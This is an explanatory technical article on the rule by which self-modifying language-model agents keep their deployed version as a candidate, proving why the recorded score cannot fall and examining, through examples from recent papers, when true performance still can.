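# Keeping the deployed version as a candidate: why a self-modifying system's score cannot fall, and when it can

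## What the rule is and where it is used

A self-modifying system is a program that produces new versions of itself, tests them, and deploys one. The idea is decades old, but since about 2024 most working examples have been *agents*. In an agent, a large language model runs commands, edits files and calls other software in a loop until it finishes a task. An agent can modify itself because it can write code, and its own instructions and tools are code.

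Nearly all of these systems run the same cycle. A *proposer* writes one or more new versions. The system runs each version on an *evaluation set*, a finite collection of tasks with an automatic check for success, and records a *score*, usually the share of tasks solved. A *gate* then selects the version to deploy, and the next round starts from that version. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the cycle slightly differently, into diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying the result. Diagnosis here means reading the logs of many failed runs to separate bugs in the surrounding software from things the model can't do.

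### What changes from version to version

Most current systems keep the language model fixed and change the *harness*, which is the prompts, code, tools and memory around the model. Shah and Kathrotia divide the harness into four editable parts. One manages how much of its own history the model sees. Another controls the loop, for instance by limiting the number of turns. A third turns the model's output into commands and file edits, and the fourth runs checks before the agent stops.

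The edits can be very small. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents revise their own harnesses. The harness for the model MiniMax M2.5 gained an instruction to create the required output file early and a warning, shown after fifty tool messages, that the model seems to be stuck. By contrast, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) opens the agent's entire source code to editing. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes HyperAgents, a system in which even the proposer can be edited, because the agent doing the tasks and the agent modifying it are in a single editable program.

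Some systems change the model's weights instead. STaR, from 2022, trains a model on its own explanations that led to correct answers, and Shah and Kathrotia note growing interest in changing weights and harness together. A harness edit is much easier to make and undo, which probably explains much of its popularity. The difference matters little when choosing between versions, because a version can be a reworded prompt or a newly trained model, as long as the system can store, score and restore it.

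### The rule

The *incumbent* is the version currently in service, and a *candidate* is any version that may go into service next. The keep-the-incumbent rule is to deploy the highest-scoring candidate, always counting the incumbent among the candidates.

```
incumbent = initial version
repeat every round:
    candidates = [incumbent] + propose(incumbent)
    scores = [score(v) for v in candidates]
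    incumbent = highest-scoring candidate (on a tie, the incumbent)
```

If every new version is worse, the incumbent stays in place. In practice, the rule is usually *greedy acceptance*, which replaces the incumbent whenever a new version's measured score is even slightly higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) writes greedy acceptance as a single inequality for agents that edit their own prompts and calls it near-universal.

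That last claim is an impression rather than a count, and the systems that Shah and Kathrotia tabulate have more varied gates. Some require that the score not fall on a second set of tasks. One keeps only edits that improve the trade-off between tasks solved and tokens used. But stricter gates usually preserve the core of the rule, which is that the incumbent stays if no edit passes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this fallback in its formal model of the loop, where the next agent is the current agent plus a validated change if there is one, and otherwise the current agent.

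### Three numbers for one version

The fourth line of the pseudocode doesn't specify whether `score(incumbent)` looks up the incumbent's stored score or runs the incumbent again. A new version has to run before it can have a score, but the incumbent already has one from when it was new.

If every run gave the same result, nobody would need to ask. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. So each version *v* has three numbers attached to it, and the argument about the rule depends on keeping them apart:

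- The *recorded score*, S(v), is the result from the first time the system tested v. It sits in a file and never changes.
- The *retested score*, S′(v), is the result of running v again on the same evaluation set. Each retest can give a different number.
- The *true performance*, J(v), is the expected result over the tasks the system will meet in use and over its own randomness.

Cai and colleagues define J in two steps. Let r(t, o) be the reward, between 0 and 1, for producing output o on task t. Average it over the outputs that v might produce on t, then average over the tasks that users bring:

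J(v) = E_t [ E_o [ r(t, o) ] ]

Nobody can observe J. The closest substitute is a score on a *held-out set*, meaning tasks that neither the proposer nor the gate has used. Retesting v on the evaluation set, even a thousand times, only estimates its average score on those tasks more precisely, and they may be easier or harder than the tasks that arrive after deployment.

A hypothetical system has an evaluation set of 50 tasks. Version A is deployed when the proposer writes version B, and the proposer writes version C one round later.

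| Version | Recorded score | Retested score | True performance J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 27 of 50 (54%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 56% |
| B | 32 of 50 (64%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 55% |
| C | 30 of 50 (60%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 59% |

B replaces A because its recorded score is higher, 64% against 54%. The gain is ten points by the recorded scores and two by the retests, but true performance drops by one point. Replacing the incumbent with a version whose true performance is no better is a *false acceptance*, which happened here even though the gate applied the rule correctly.

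C then scores 60%. A gate that uses B's recorded score of 64% rejects C. A gate that runs B again gets 58% and deploys C, which is the better decision because J rises from 55% to 59%. A luckier retest could easily have kept B in place. When C is deployed, the recorded score of the deployed version falls from 64% to 60%, even though the system has improved.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is much older than language models. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of possible solutions to a problem, scores each one, and creates new ones by recombining and mutating the better ones. In the basic form, the new generation completely replaces the old one, so the best solution found so far can be lost. Carrying that solution over unchanged is called *elitism*, and textbooks usually trace it to Kenneth De Jong's 1975 doctoral thesis.

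The same thesis, De Jong's *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, measures performance in two ways. On-line performance counts every version tried, which suits a system that people are using while it tunes itself. Off-line performance counts only the improvements, which suits cases where testing can happen away from the system in use. The keep-the-incumbent rule belongs to the off-line setting, where a terrible candidate uses some computing time but never reaches users. An agent that tries out new versions on live users is in the on-line setting, where users encounter a bad version before the gate rejects it.

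The related field of evolution strategies has a notation for whether parents compete with their offspring. Let μ be the number of parents and λ the number of offspring in each generation. Under *plus selection*, written (μ+λ), parents and offspring compete for places in the next generation. Under *comma selection*, written (μ,λ), only the offspring compete, so even the best parent is discarded. The keep-the-incumbent rule is plus selection with a single parent, (1+λ), and greedy acceptance on one proposal at a time is the smallest case, (1+1).

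Under comma selection, the best score can fall from one generation to the next. People use it because in evolution strategies each solution also carries its own mutation settings, such as how large a step its offspring take. Under plus selection, a parent with a high score and bad settings can survive for a long time while its offspring keep failing, whereas comma selection discards it. However, a standard genetic algorithm does not in general converge to the best solution without elitism, which means always keeping the best solution found so far. With elitism it does converge, provided that mutation can reach every possible solution.

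Programmers in this field also ran into the difference between recorded and retested scores. GAUL, a software library for genetic algorithms, has one setting that lets parents survive, one that discards them, and one that re-evaluates them all and passes on only those that still rank high enough.

### Proof instead of a score

The most demanding ancestor does without a score altogether. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts out with a way of solving problems, a search procedure for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what the program may assume about its environment, and a utility function u, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of its life. The proof search runs until it finds a theorem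 of this form:

u(switch to the new code now) > u(do not switch)

The machine switches only once it has proved that switching has higher utility than not switching. The incumbent is in this comparison too, on the right-hand side. If the machine does not switch, the old code keeps searching for other rewrites, so the utility of not switching already includes the value of waiting for something better. This is how Schmidhuber can show that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal and not just an improvement, given the utility function and as long as the axioms are consistent. He also allows a relaxed form with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse.

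Both sides of the inequality are expected utilities, the same kind of quantity as J, so a lucky run cannot affect the comparison. But the machine has to pass over every improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and Schmidhuber points out that one can construct environments in which it never proves any. The proof also guarantees an improvement only if the axioms about the environment are true. The approach doesn't work for an agent built on a language model, because nobody has axioms that imply rewording its prompt will help it solve more tasks. Later systems that borrowed the name, such as the Gödel Agent of 2024 and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 (which also keeps an archive of older versions to search from), test their changes instead of proving that they help.

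### The rule in the agents of 2025 and 2026

Testing is now the norm, and builders apply the rule in different ways. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues retest the current harness in every round on the same tasks as the new versions, and their gate uses these new scores. They split the tasks into two parts and accept an edit only if the number of solved tasks rises on at least one part and falls on neither. If no edit passes, the harness stays as it was.

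If several compatible edits each pass on their own, the system departs from the pseudocode above by merging them and deploying the result without comparing it with the incumbent. Two edits that help separately could interfere with each other. Zhang and colleagues report that no promoted harness did worse on either part of the tasks, so skipping the comparison may have done little harm in their runs.

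The three quantities are also easy to confuse in their results. They tried three models on three benchmarks, and in all nine combinations the final harness solved more tasks than the initial one on both parts. The largest overall gain was on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several applications, where the model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0%. They call the second part of the tasks "held-out" because the proposer never sees it, but the gate uses it in every round, so by the stricter definition it belongs to the evaluation set. A gate that refuses any edit with a loss on either part will tend to produce gains on both, so improvement in all nine combinations is weaker evidence about J than it looks. However, a gain as large as 40 points is hard to attribute to lucky runs.

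In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), a coding agent explores many edits to its own code, then returns the version with the highest recorded number of solved tasks, or the earliest such version if there is a tie. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, this count is based on 48 tasks. The returned version is then tested on 100 tasks that were not used to choose it, where it scored 87.0% over twelve runs with GPT-4o. Using separate tasks to choose a version and to report its performance is good practice, but far from universal.

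Other systems can also undo changes. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) logs every change and rolls back ineffective edits file by file. MOSS, which Cai and colleagues describe as bringing this kind of self-editing to agents in production, requires the user's approval before deployment and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks. Some teams have moved away from simply comparing averages. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks. Its gate at first accepted an edit if the average change was positive and no benchmark got worse, but its builders later introduced a statistical test.

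All of these gates compare recorded or fresh measurements, but the people who rely on the deployed agent depend on J. Which of these three quantities does the rule protect?

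## The proof and the conditions it needs

The rule protects the recorded score S, and the proof takes two lines.

Let v_t be the incumbent at the start of round t, and let P_t be the set of new versions that the proposer writes in that round. The gate deploys the highest-scoring member of {v_t} ∪ P_t, so

S(v_{t+1}) = max { S(v) : v ∈ {v_t} ∪ P_t } ≥ S(v_t)

because the largest number in a set is at least as large as any other number in it, and S(v_t) is in this set. Applying the inequality in every round gives

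S(v_0) ≤ S(v_1) ≤ S(v_2) ≤ … ≤ S(v_T)

The same induction proves the slightly stronger result that S(v_T) is the highest score of any version the system has tried. This holds because the winner of each round scores at least as high as everything else in that round, and later incumbents never score lower.

If the score is a count of solved tasks and ties go to the incumbent, every replacement raises the score by at least one. Version A in the earlier example started at 27 of 50, so that system can replace its incumbent at most 23 times.

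The proof makes no assumption about the proposer. It could be an excellent language model, a generator of random text or a program written to make the agent worse. A version that crashes scores zero and loses. This is most of the rule's appeal, since nobody can prove much about what a language model will write next. Schmidhuber's machine needs a new proof for each rewrite, whereas here one proof covers all of them. (The exception is a proposer that can alter the scoring itself, which is a matter for a later section.)

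The proof doesn't guarantee that the score will rise. If the proposer never finds a better candidate, the score stays the same. The proof also holds if S measures something worthless, such as the number of commas in the prompt.

The argument also does not carry over to true performance J, because the gate never computes a maximum of J. Cai and colleagues prove a result about J under stronger assumptions. They fix the reward and the distribution of user tasks, and require each accepted change to pass a statistical check that guarantees a gain of Δ_k. For a chosen error rate β, the final agent's J then exceeds the initial agent's by at least the sum of these gains, with probability at least 1 − β. This bound holds even though each round depends on the ones before it.

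The proof about S has no error rate, but it does rely on five conditions, most of them hidden in the notation:

- S is the same function in every round.
- S returns the same value every time for the same version.
- The system can restore the incumbent exactly.
- The gate scores the same thing that the system then deploys.
- The comparison is transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

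### A score that changes between rounds

If the system uses new tasks in each round, round t has its own score S_t, and the proof gives S_1(v_2) ≥ S_1(v_1) and S_2(v_3) ≥ S_2(v_2). But S_1(v_2) and S_2(v_2) can differ, so these inequalities don't imply that S_2(v_3) ≥ S_1(v_1).

Two versions and two sets of tasks are enough for a counterexample:

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday's tasks | 60% | 70% |
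| Tuesday's tasks | 60% | 50% |

If the gate alternates between these sets and the proposer keeps offering the other version, B replaces A every Monday and A replaces B every Tuesday. Each decision is right for that day's tasks, but the deployed score on Monday's tasks drops from 70% to 60% every Tuesday, and the score on Tuesday's tasks drops from 60% to 50% every Monday.

Builders know about this problem and deal with it to different degrees. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that is tested on simulated conversations. The system compiles the test from the latest operating procedures and then freezes it, so all candidates face the same cases. The guarantee holds as long as that test stays in use, and a new test starts a new series of comparisons. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends freezing the tasks, software environment, random seeds and budgets for the round. This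 makes each comparison fair, but the guarantee extends over many rounds only if the same settings stay frozen through all of them.

*SkillNEO* (2026), a method for evolving an agent's written skills, uses a score, S_g(v), that depends on the generation g because it is the average reward in the current batch of comparisons. The method adds minimum margins and checks against historical scores, which should limit the damage from this dependence.

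Even with the same tasks, the chain breaks if the gate reruns the incumbent and gets a lower score, as it did with version B in the earlier example. Comparing against recorded scores restores the guarantee but can keep a version in service only because its recorded score was lucky. A later section covers this kind of noise.

### An incumbent that comes back changed

In the pseudocode, the system can store the incumbent and later restore it unchanged. Many agents, however, write to a memory while they work, and what they write during a trial can remain there afterward.

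Suppose a harness scores 60% with an empty notes file. The system tries a candidate that is bad at searching, and during the trial the candidate writes "avoid the search tool" in the notes file. The gate rejects the candidate and restores the old prompts and code but leaves the notes file alone. The old harness now reads the note, stops searching and solves 50% of the tasks, though its recorded score is still 60%.

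*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a robot arm. In the paper's system, ROBO-COP, a vision-language model called the orchestrator writes short programs that combine scripted motions with calls to a learned control policy. The orchestrator also keeps a memory of what worked. From time to time the system retrains the policy on its own successful movements and tries the new version on the next batch of tasks. If the new policy keeps failing, the memory fills up with advice against using the learned policy at all. Restoring the old weights doesn't remove that advice, so the orchestrator would tend to avoid the old policy even though it hadn't caused the failures.

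ROBO-COP therefore edits the memory after each decision. It rewrites entries that refer to the candidate and marks the discouraging advice as unverified for the policy now in use. This doesn't restore the memory exactly as it was before the trial, but a full rollback would also erase anything useful the robot had learned about the tasks in the meantime.

A software agent can be stricter. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an agent that keeps only short-term conversation context between sessions. Longer-lived knowledge has to go into versioned files that pass an evaluation first, so rolling back means loading the previous files.

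### Scoring one thing and deploying another

ROBO-COP also shows how a gate can score the wrong thing. During a trial, the orchestrator tries the new policy first. If that fails, it falls back on the old policy or a scripted motion, which often finishes the task. This is sensible for a robot that has work to do, but it means the task success rate measures the combined performance of the new policy and its fallbacks.

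Some invented numbers show how badly this could go. Say the old policy completes 60% of tasks and the new one 20%, and the old policy does just as well after a failed attempt as from a fresh start. The success rate during the trial is

20% + 80% × 60% = 68%

A gate that compares 68% with 60% deploys the new policy. The old policy is then no longer available as a backup, so success falls to 20%, plus whatever the scripted motions can save. In the same comparison, even a new policy that failed every time would tie with the old one at 60%, as long as it didn't knock anything over.

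Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid this by checking individual skills. A language-model reviewer goes through the calls to the new policy and judges what each one achieved. The new policy must deliver on the skills it trained for, and it may not lose more than a set tolerance on overall success or on skills that earlier updates added. (The tolerance alone means that the strict chain of inequalities doesn't hold for this system.)

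In simulation, the gate rejected 5 of 12 candidates, including the first candidate on four of the ten tasks. The rejections seem justified, because on three of those four tasks, a variant that retrained on a fixed schedule and deployed every result did worse than one that never changed its policy.

Across all ten tasks, success on held-out trials was 73.8% for ROBO-COP, 65.8% for the fixed schedule and 64.8% for the unchanged policy. The gate doesn't account for the whole difference, because ROBO-COP was also 5.5 points ahead of the unchanged policy on the four tasks where it never adopted an update. On those tasks, the two systems differed only in their memories and histories. Each system learned only once per task, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

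Self-Harness also breaks this condition, by merging edits that each passed on their own. One edit might add an instruction to create the output file early, and another might add an instruction to stop once the file exists. Either could raise the score alone, but together they would make the agent stop with an empty file.

### Verdicts that form a cycle

Any gate that compares numbers is automatically transitive, but some gates don't use numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, replace the score with a language model that compares the outputs of the old and new versions and picks the better one. They do this because a reliable score can require many labelled examples and a lot of expertise. In each round the model compares the two versions on three examples, and the new version passes if it wins at least as many comparisons as the old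 one.

Now suppose the model ranks the outputs of three versions like this:

| Example | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose A is in service. C beats A on examples 2 and 3, so C replaces it. B then beats C on examples 1 and 2 and replaces it. A beats B on examples 1 and 3, so the system returns to A after three changes, each accepted as an improvement. The model was consistent on every example. The cycle comes from counting majorities and is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

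Language-model judges can also cycle on a single example, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for comparing chat models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three models were similar in quality, which is a problem for self-modifying systems because their successive versions often differ by a single edit.

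Later judges also produce cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four and found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples on average. But the cycles cluster, and 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. For long written answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the three studies use different material, so the numbers don't establish a trend.

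Averaging over many examples does a lot to prevent cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and showed each pair of answers in both orders. When they used a random order and a single call, a few cycles appeared. A gate that relies on three examples gets little of this protection.

Another option is to turn the verdicts into ratings. Xu and colleagues have every model play every other, then fit a number to each so that the differences between the numbers predict which model wins. Liu and colleagues use chess-style Elo ratings in one of their variants, Soft Elo. Ratings restore transitivity because they are numbers, but a version's rating changes whenever it plays another match, so the gate no longer meets the condition that the same version always has the same score.

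A gate without the guarantee can still work well. Liu and colleagues compared their variants with GEPA, a prompt optimiser that uses scores throughout, on 20 combinations of model and task. Adaptive Focus, a variant that uses verdicts at the gate but still picks parents by score, did better than GEPA on test tasks in 17 of the 20. Soft Elo, which uses no scores during the search, did better in 12 and tied in one. However, for every method they report the test result of the version with the best validation score. The final choice was therefore based on an ordinary score, so any cycling during the search would have done limited harm.

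### Thirty versions in a chain

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sports Agent*, describe a commercial agent that answers questions about sports for users in China. Its prompts and skills went through 30 versions, each building on the one before. They scored all 30 on one fixed test set. Version 1 got 78.2, version 19 got 89.5, and version 30 got 89.0.

If the gate had applied the keep-the-incumbent rule to these scores, the final version would have scored at least 89.5. Sports Agent's gate is stricter than greedy acceptance in one respect, because a set of edits must improve the score by more than a noise threshold. But it compares versions on held-out questions from the latest batch of user traffic, typically one day's worth, so S changes every round, and a version that scores higher on one day's questions can do worse on the fixed test set.

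The system also allows small losses on purpose. After accepting new edits it tries to tidy up, merging overlapping instructions and retiring harmful ones. It keeps the tidier version if

score(tidied) ≥ score(before tidying) − ε

Chen and colleagues argue that a cleanup rarely raises the score by much, so a gate that required a clear gain would reject nearly all cleanups and the prompts would only grow. That seems right, but the losses can add up. If ε were half a point, the gate would permit 29 updates to lower the score by as much as 14.5 points in total.

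The half-point drop from version 19 to version 30 could easily be noise. Chen and colleagues give one score per version and no margin of error, so the noise can only be estimated roughly. If the test had 500 questions, like the set they use elsewhere to compare the original and evolved systems, and scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would have a standard error of 20/√500, or about 0.9 points. Both versions answered the same questions, which cancels some of the variation, but a gap of 0.5 would stand out only if their scores were almost perfectly correlated across questions. Version 19's score is also probably high partly by chance, since it is the highest of 30 measurements.

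The gain of 10.8 points since version 1 is about twelve times that standard error, so noise can't explain it. The agent probably improved a great deal and then levelled off. Going back to version 19 might have made no difference to users.

### RSEA and the claim to be "monotone-safe"

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) centres its method on the keep-the-incumbent rule. Its agent, RSEA, keeps the language model fixed and evolves a short text placed before each task. The text has three layers: a general strategy, a list of reusable skills, and a playbook of step-by-step procedures. When the text is empty, RSEA is identical to its base agent, ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

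The development tasks form two separate sets. The agent learns from its attempts on the evolve set, and the gate scores each new text on the validation set:

```
working = best = empty text
best_score = score(empty text)
repeat every generation:
    new = rewrite(working, logs of its runs on the evolve set)
    new_score = score(new)
    if new_score >= score(working):  working = new
    if new_score > best_score:  best = new; best_score = new_score
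return best
```

The system keeps two incumbents, a working text and a best text. Each rewrite starts from the working text and can replace it by matching its score. The agent rescores the working text in each generation, so it could drift downwards through noise. The system returns the best text, which a rewrite can replace only by scoring strictly higher than the best text's recorded score.

The best text meets all five conditions: the validation set stays the same, the recorded score can't change, restoring a text is trivial, the returned text is the one the gate scored, and the scores are numbers. The returned text's recorded validation score is therefore at least as high as the empty text's.

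Nguyen and colleagues write that this makes self-evolution "monotone-safe" and that a loop with such a gate "cannot do worse than not evolving at all". That is true only of the recorded validation score, not of a second run on the same validation tasks or of new tasks. They acknowledge part of this in their limitations, noting that when the validation set is small, the guarantee applies to that set and not to every test. The set was small on ALFWorld, their main benchmark, where the evolve and validation sets came from a pool of only 30 tasks.

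Elsewhere they define monotone-safe by results, as never doing significantly worse than the base agent. The test results were as follows:

| Benchmark | Test size | Base agent | RSEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 134 tasks, 5 runs each | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| GAIA (questions that need web search and tools) | 30 tasks | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| τ-bench (customer service for a shop) | 60 tasks | 41.7% | 40.0% |
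| WebShop (finding products to buy) | 100 tasks | 0.429 | 0.437 |

Only the ALFWorld difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015), and that p-value is probably a little too low, because the test treats five runs of the same task as independent. On WebShop, every rewritten text did worse than the empty one on the validation set, so RSEA returned the empty text. The two WebShop numbers therefore come from running the same agent twice, and the gap between them is noise.

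The losses on GAIA and τ-bench are one task each, which is no evidence that RSEA does harm. But "never significantly worse" is a weak claim with so few tasks. The base agent solved 5 of the 30 GAIA tasks, so even an agent that solved none would not have been significantly worse (p = 0.06) by McNemar's exact test, which counts the tasks that only one of two agents solved. On τ-bench, RSEA would have needed a net loss of at least six tasks, or 10 percentage points, to be significantly worse by the same test.

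τ-bench also shows how little a rising score can mean. The best validation score there went from 20% to 36% over the generations, exactly as the proof allows, while on the test tasks RSEA solved 24 of 60 and the base agent 25.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran RSEA on ALFWorld without a separate validation set, choosing texts by their scores on the same tasks the agent had learned from. The selected text reached 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test tasks. They call this severe overfitting, and the 33-point drop shows that the selection score was useless as an estimate of true performance. The proof also applied to this run, because the inequality holds whichever tasks S uses.

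The separate validation set improved the test score only slightly in the ablation. RSEA scored 67.3% with its usual gate. The overfitted text scored 0.6 points lower, still above the base agent's 63.6%. These percentages match 109, 108 and 103 successes out of 162, the number of runs in a companion experiment on the same benchmark. If this experiment was the same size, the whole measured benefit of the validation set was one extra success.

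The stronger evidence for a gate comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites its notes as it works, without a gate. It scored 70.7% on ALFWorld, slightly above RSEA, but only 0.136 on WebShop, where the base agent scored 0.429. RSEA avoided this kind of collapse by returning the empty text. The two methods also write different kinds of notes, so the gate may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the expectation that a gate that can fall back on the original agent should catch a large drop that shows up clearly on a few dozen tasks, even when it can't distinguish a small improvement from a small loss.

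## Using the rule for deployment but not for search

A system that never changes itself satisfies the keep-the-incumbent rule. RSEA came close to this on WebShop, where it returned the agent it had started with, so performance stayed the same.

The rule can make it harder for a system to find better versions. The pseudocode uses one variable, `incumbent`, for both the version in service and the version that the proposer edits next, but the proof only requires it to hold the version in service.

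### What Rudolph proved

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence analysis of canonical genetic algorithms*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that a standard genetic algorithm whose solutions are strings of bits converges to the best solution only if it always keeps the best one found so far. Otherwise, it fails to converge whatever the starting population, recombination method or function to be optimised.

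The proof treats the population as the state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Mutation can flip any combination of bits, so every population has a positive probability of leading to any other. The chain therefore keeps returning to every possible population, including those that lack the best solution, so the algorithm repeatedly finds the best solution and loses it unless it keeps a copy.

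With a single incumbent, the search converges to the best version if each round produces that version with probability at least p, where p is above zero. The probability of not having found it after T rounds is at most (1 − p)^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. Finding it takes at most 1/p rounds on average.

That is no promise about any practical length of time, because p can be tiny. Suppose the best version differs from the current one in a single passage of 100 words, and the proposer has an even chance of getting each word right. Then p is 2^−100, and at one proposal per second the average wait is about 4 × 10^22 years. Rudolph (1997), in *Genetic algorithms*, treats the expected time to find the best solution as a separate problem. (The bit strings are not the obstacle. Rudolph, in *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces*, gives conditions for convergence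 in any search space, as long as the algorithm keeps the best solution.)

The value of p can also shrink as the search goes on. In *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, Rudolph proves that algorithms that adjust their own mutations have, in general, a probability below one of reaching the best solution. For example, if the chance of finding the best version is 1/4 in the first round and halves in every round after that, the probability of never finding it is about 58%. Self-modifying agents can have the same problem when each version writes the next, because an agent that breaks its own file-editing tool has p = 0 from then on.

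### Two edits that only work together

A system can also get stuck in a more ordinary way, when an improvement takes just two edits and neither works alone. Suppose a coding agent's editing tool rewrites whole files, and the agent would do better with a tool that replaces a range of lines. The change requires a new tool and new instructions for using it. If only the tool changes, the model keeps sending whole files, which the new tool rejects. Changing only the instructions also fails, because the model then sends line ranges that the old tool can't handle.

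| Version | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Old tool, old instructions (in service) | 60% |
| New tool, old instructions | 45% |
| Old tool, new instructions | 40% |
| New tool, new instructions | 72% |

The deployed version is a *local optimum*, meaning any single edit lowers its score, although a better version exists two edits away. A gate that also controls the search correctly rejects each of those two edits, since neither is fit for use on its own.

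Suppose one proposal in 100 contains the tool edit alone, one in 100 contains the instruction edit alone, and one in 10,000 contains both. Under the keep-the-incumbent rule, finding both takes 10,000 rounds on average. A search that can also edit inferior versions finds one of the two edits after about 50 rounds and, if it then edits only that version, finds the other after about 100 more. In practice, there is no way to tell which inferior version needs only the other edit to succeed. But even if the search edits the right version in only one round out of ten, the total is about 1,050 rounds.

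A language model is a better proposer than the one in this example, because it can propose a new tool and the instructions that tool needs in the same edit. Local optima should matter more when it is hard to predict that two changes are needed together, for instance when the second problem appears only after an edit has fixed the first.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps everything that works

The remedy is to deploy the best version while developing others as well:

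```
archive = [initial version]
repeat every round:
    parent = choose(archive)
    child = propose(parent)
    if child works: add child to archive with its score
deploy the highest-scoring version in the archive
```

The proof still holds after this change. The archive only grows, so its highest recorded score can't fall, no matter how the function `choose` picks parents.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that starts with a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system selects an agent from the archive, and that agent modifies its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

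An agent's chance of selection is proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where s is its score, c is the number of its children that can edit code, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A childless agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten such children, the two have almost the same chance. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.

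After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Greedy acceptance would have rejected both, so it could not have followed this path, though it might have found another path to a high score.

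Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, and it did much worse. But in that run the system always edited the latest working version, however low its score, so it didn't reject lower-scoring versions either. The result shows that always editing the latest working version is a bad policy. A fair test of the archive would need a third run in which the system edits only the best version so far.

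### A version's score and its descendants

An archive raises the question of which version to edit next. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers, on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. For every agent in a finished search, they took the highest score among its descendants and measured how well different quantities predicted it. They included SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe as hill-climbing. The correlations, weighted by the number of test runs behind each prediction, were:

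| Predictor | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| The agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| The pooled score of the agent's clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A *clade* is an agent together with all its descendants, and its pooled score is the share of all their test runs that succeeded. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solved 60 of 180, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its descendants 99 of 180. A has a higher score than B, but B's clade has a success rate of 51%, against 38% for A's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random plausible success rate for each clade and develops the one with the highest draw, so it would usually develop B, though weaker clades are sometimes developed too. When calculating the correlations, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the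 best descendant, because otherwise the pooled score would have partly predicted itself.

The gap between the predictors may be smaller than it appears in the table. Without the weights, the clade score's correlation on SWE-bench drops to 0.512, close to SICA's 0.444. Pooling also combines more test runs, which makes any estimate steadier. So the agents' own scores probably predict less well partly because of measurement error, rather than entirely because coding well differs from having good descendants.

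Schmidhuber's original machine would not have needed such an estimate, because its utility function counts everything that follows from a rewrite. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew exactly what each clade would achieve could make the same decisions as that machine. Their result assumes, among other things, that proofs use no resources and that the reward depends only on the final agent.

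Each method in the comparison had a budget of 800 test runs. The best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 tasks (56.7%), against 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50.0%) for SICA. SICA's search also broke down with repeated errors before it had used half its budget. Differences of two tasks are weak evidence that one way of choosing parents beats another. The saving in computing time is clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

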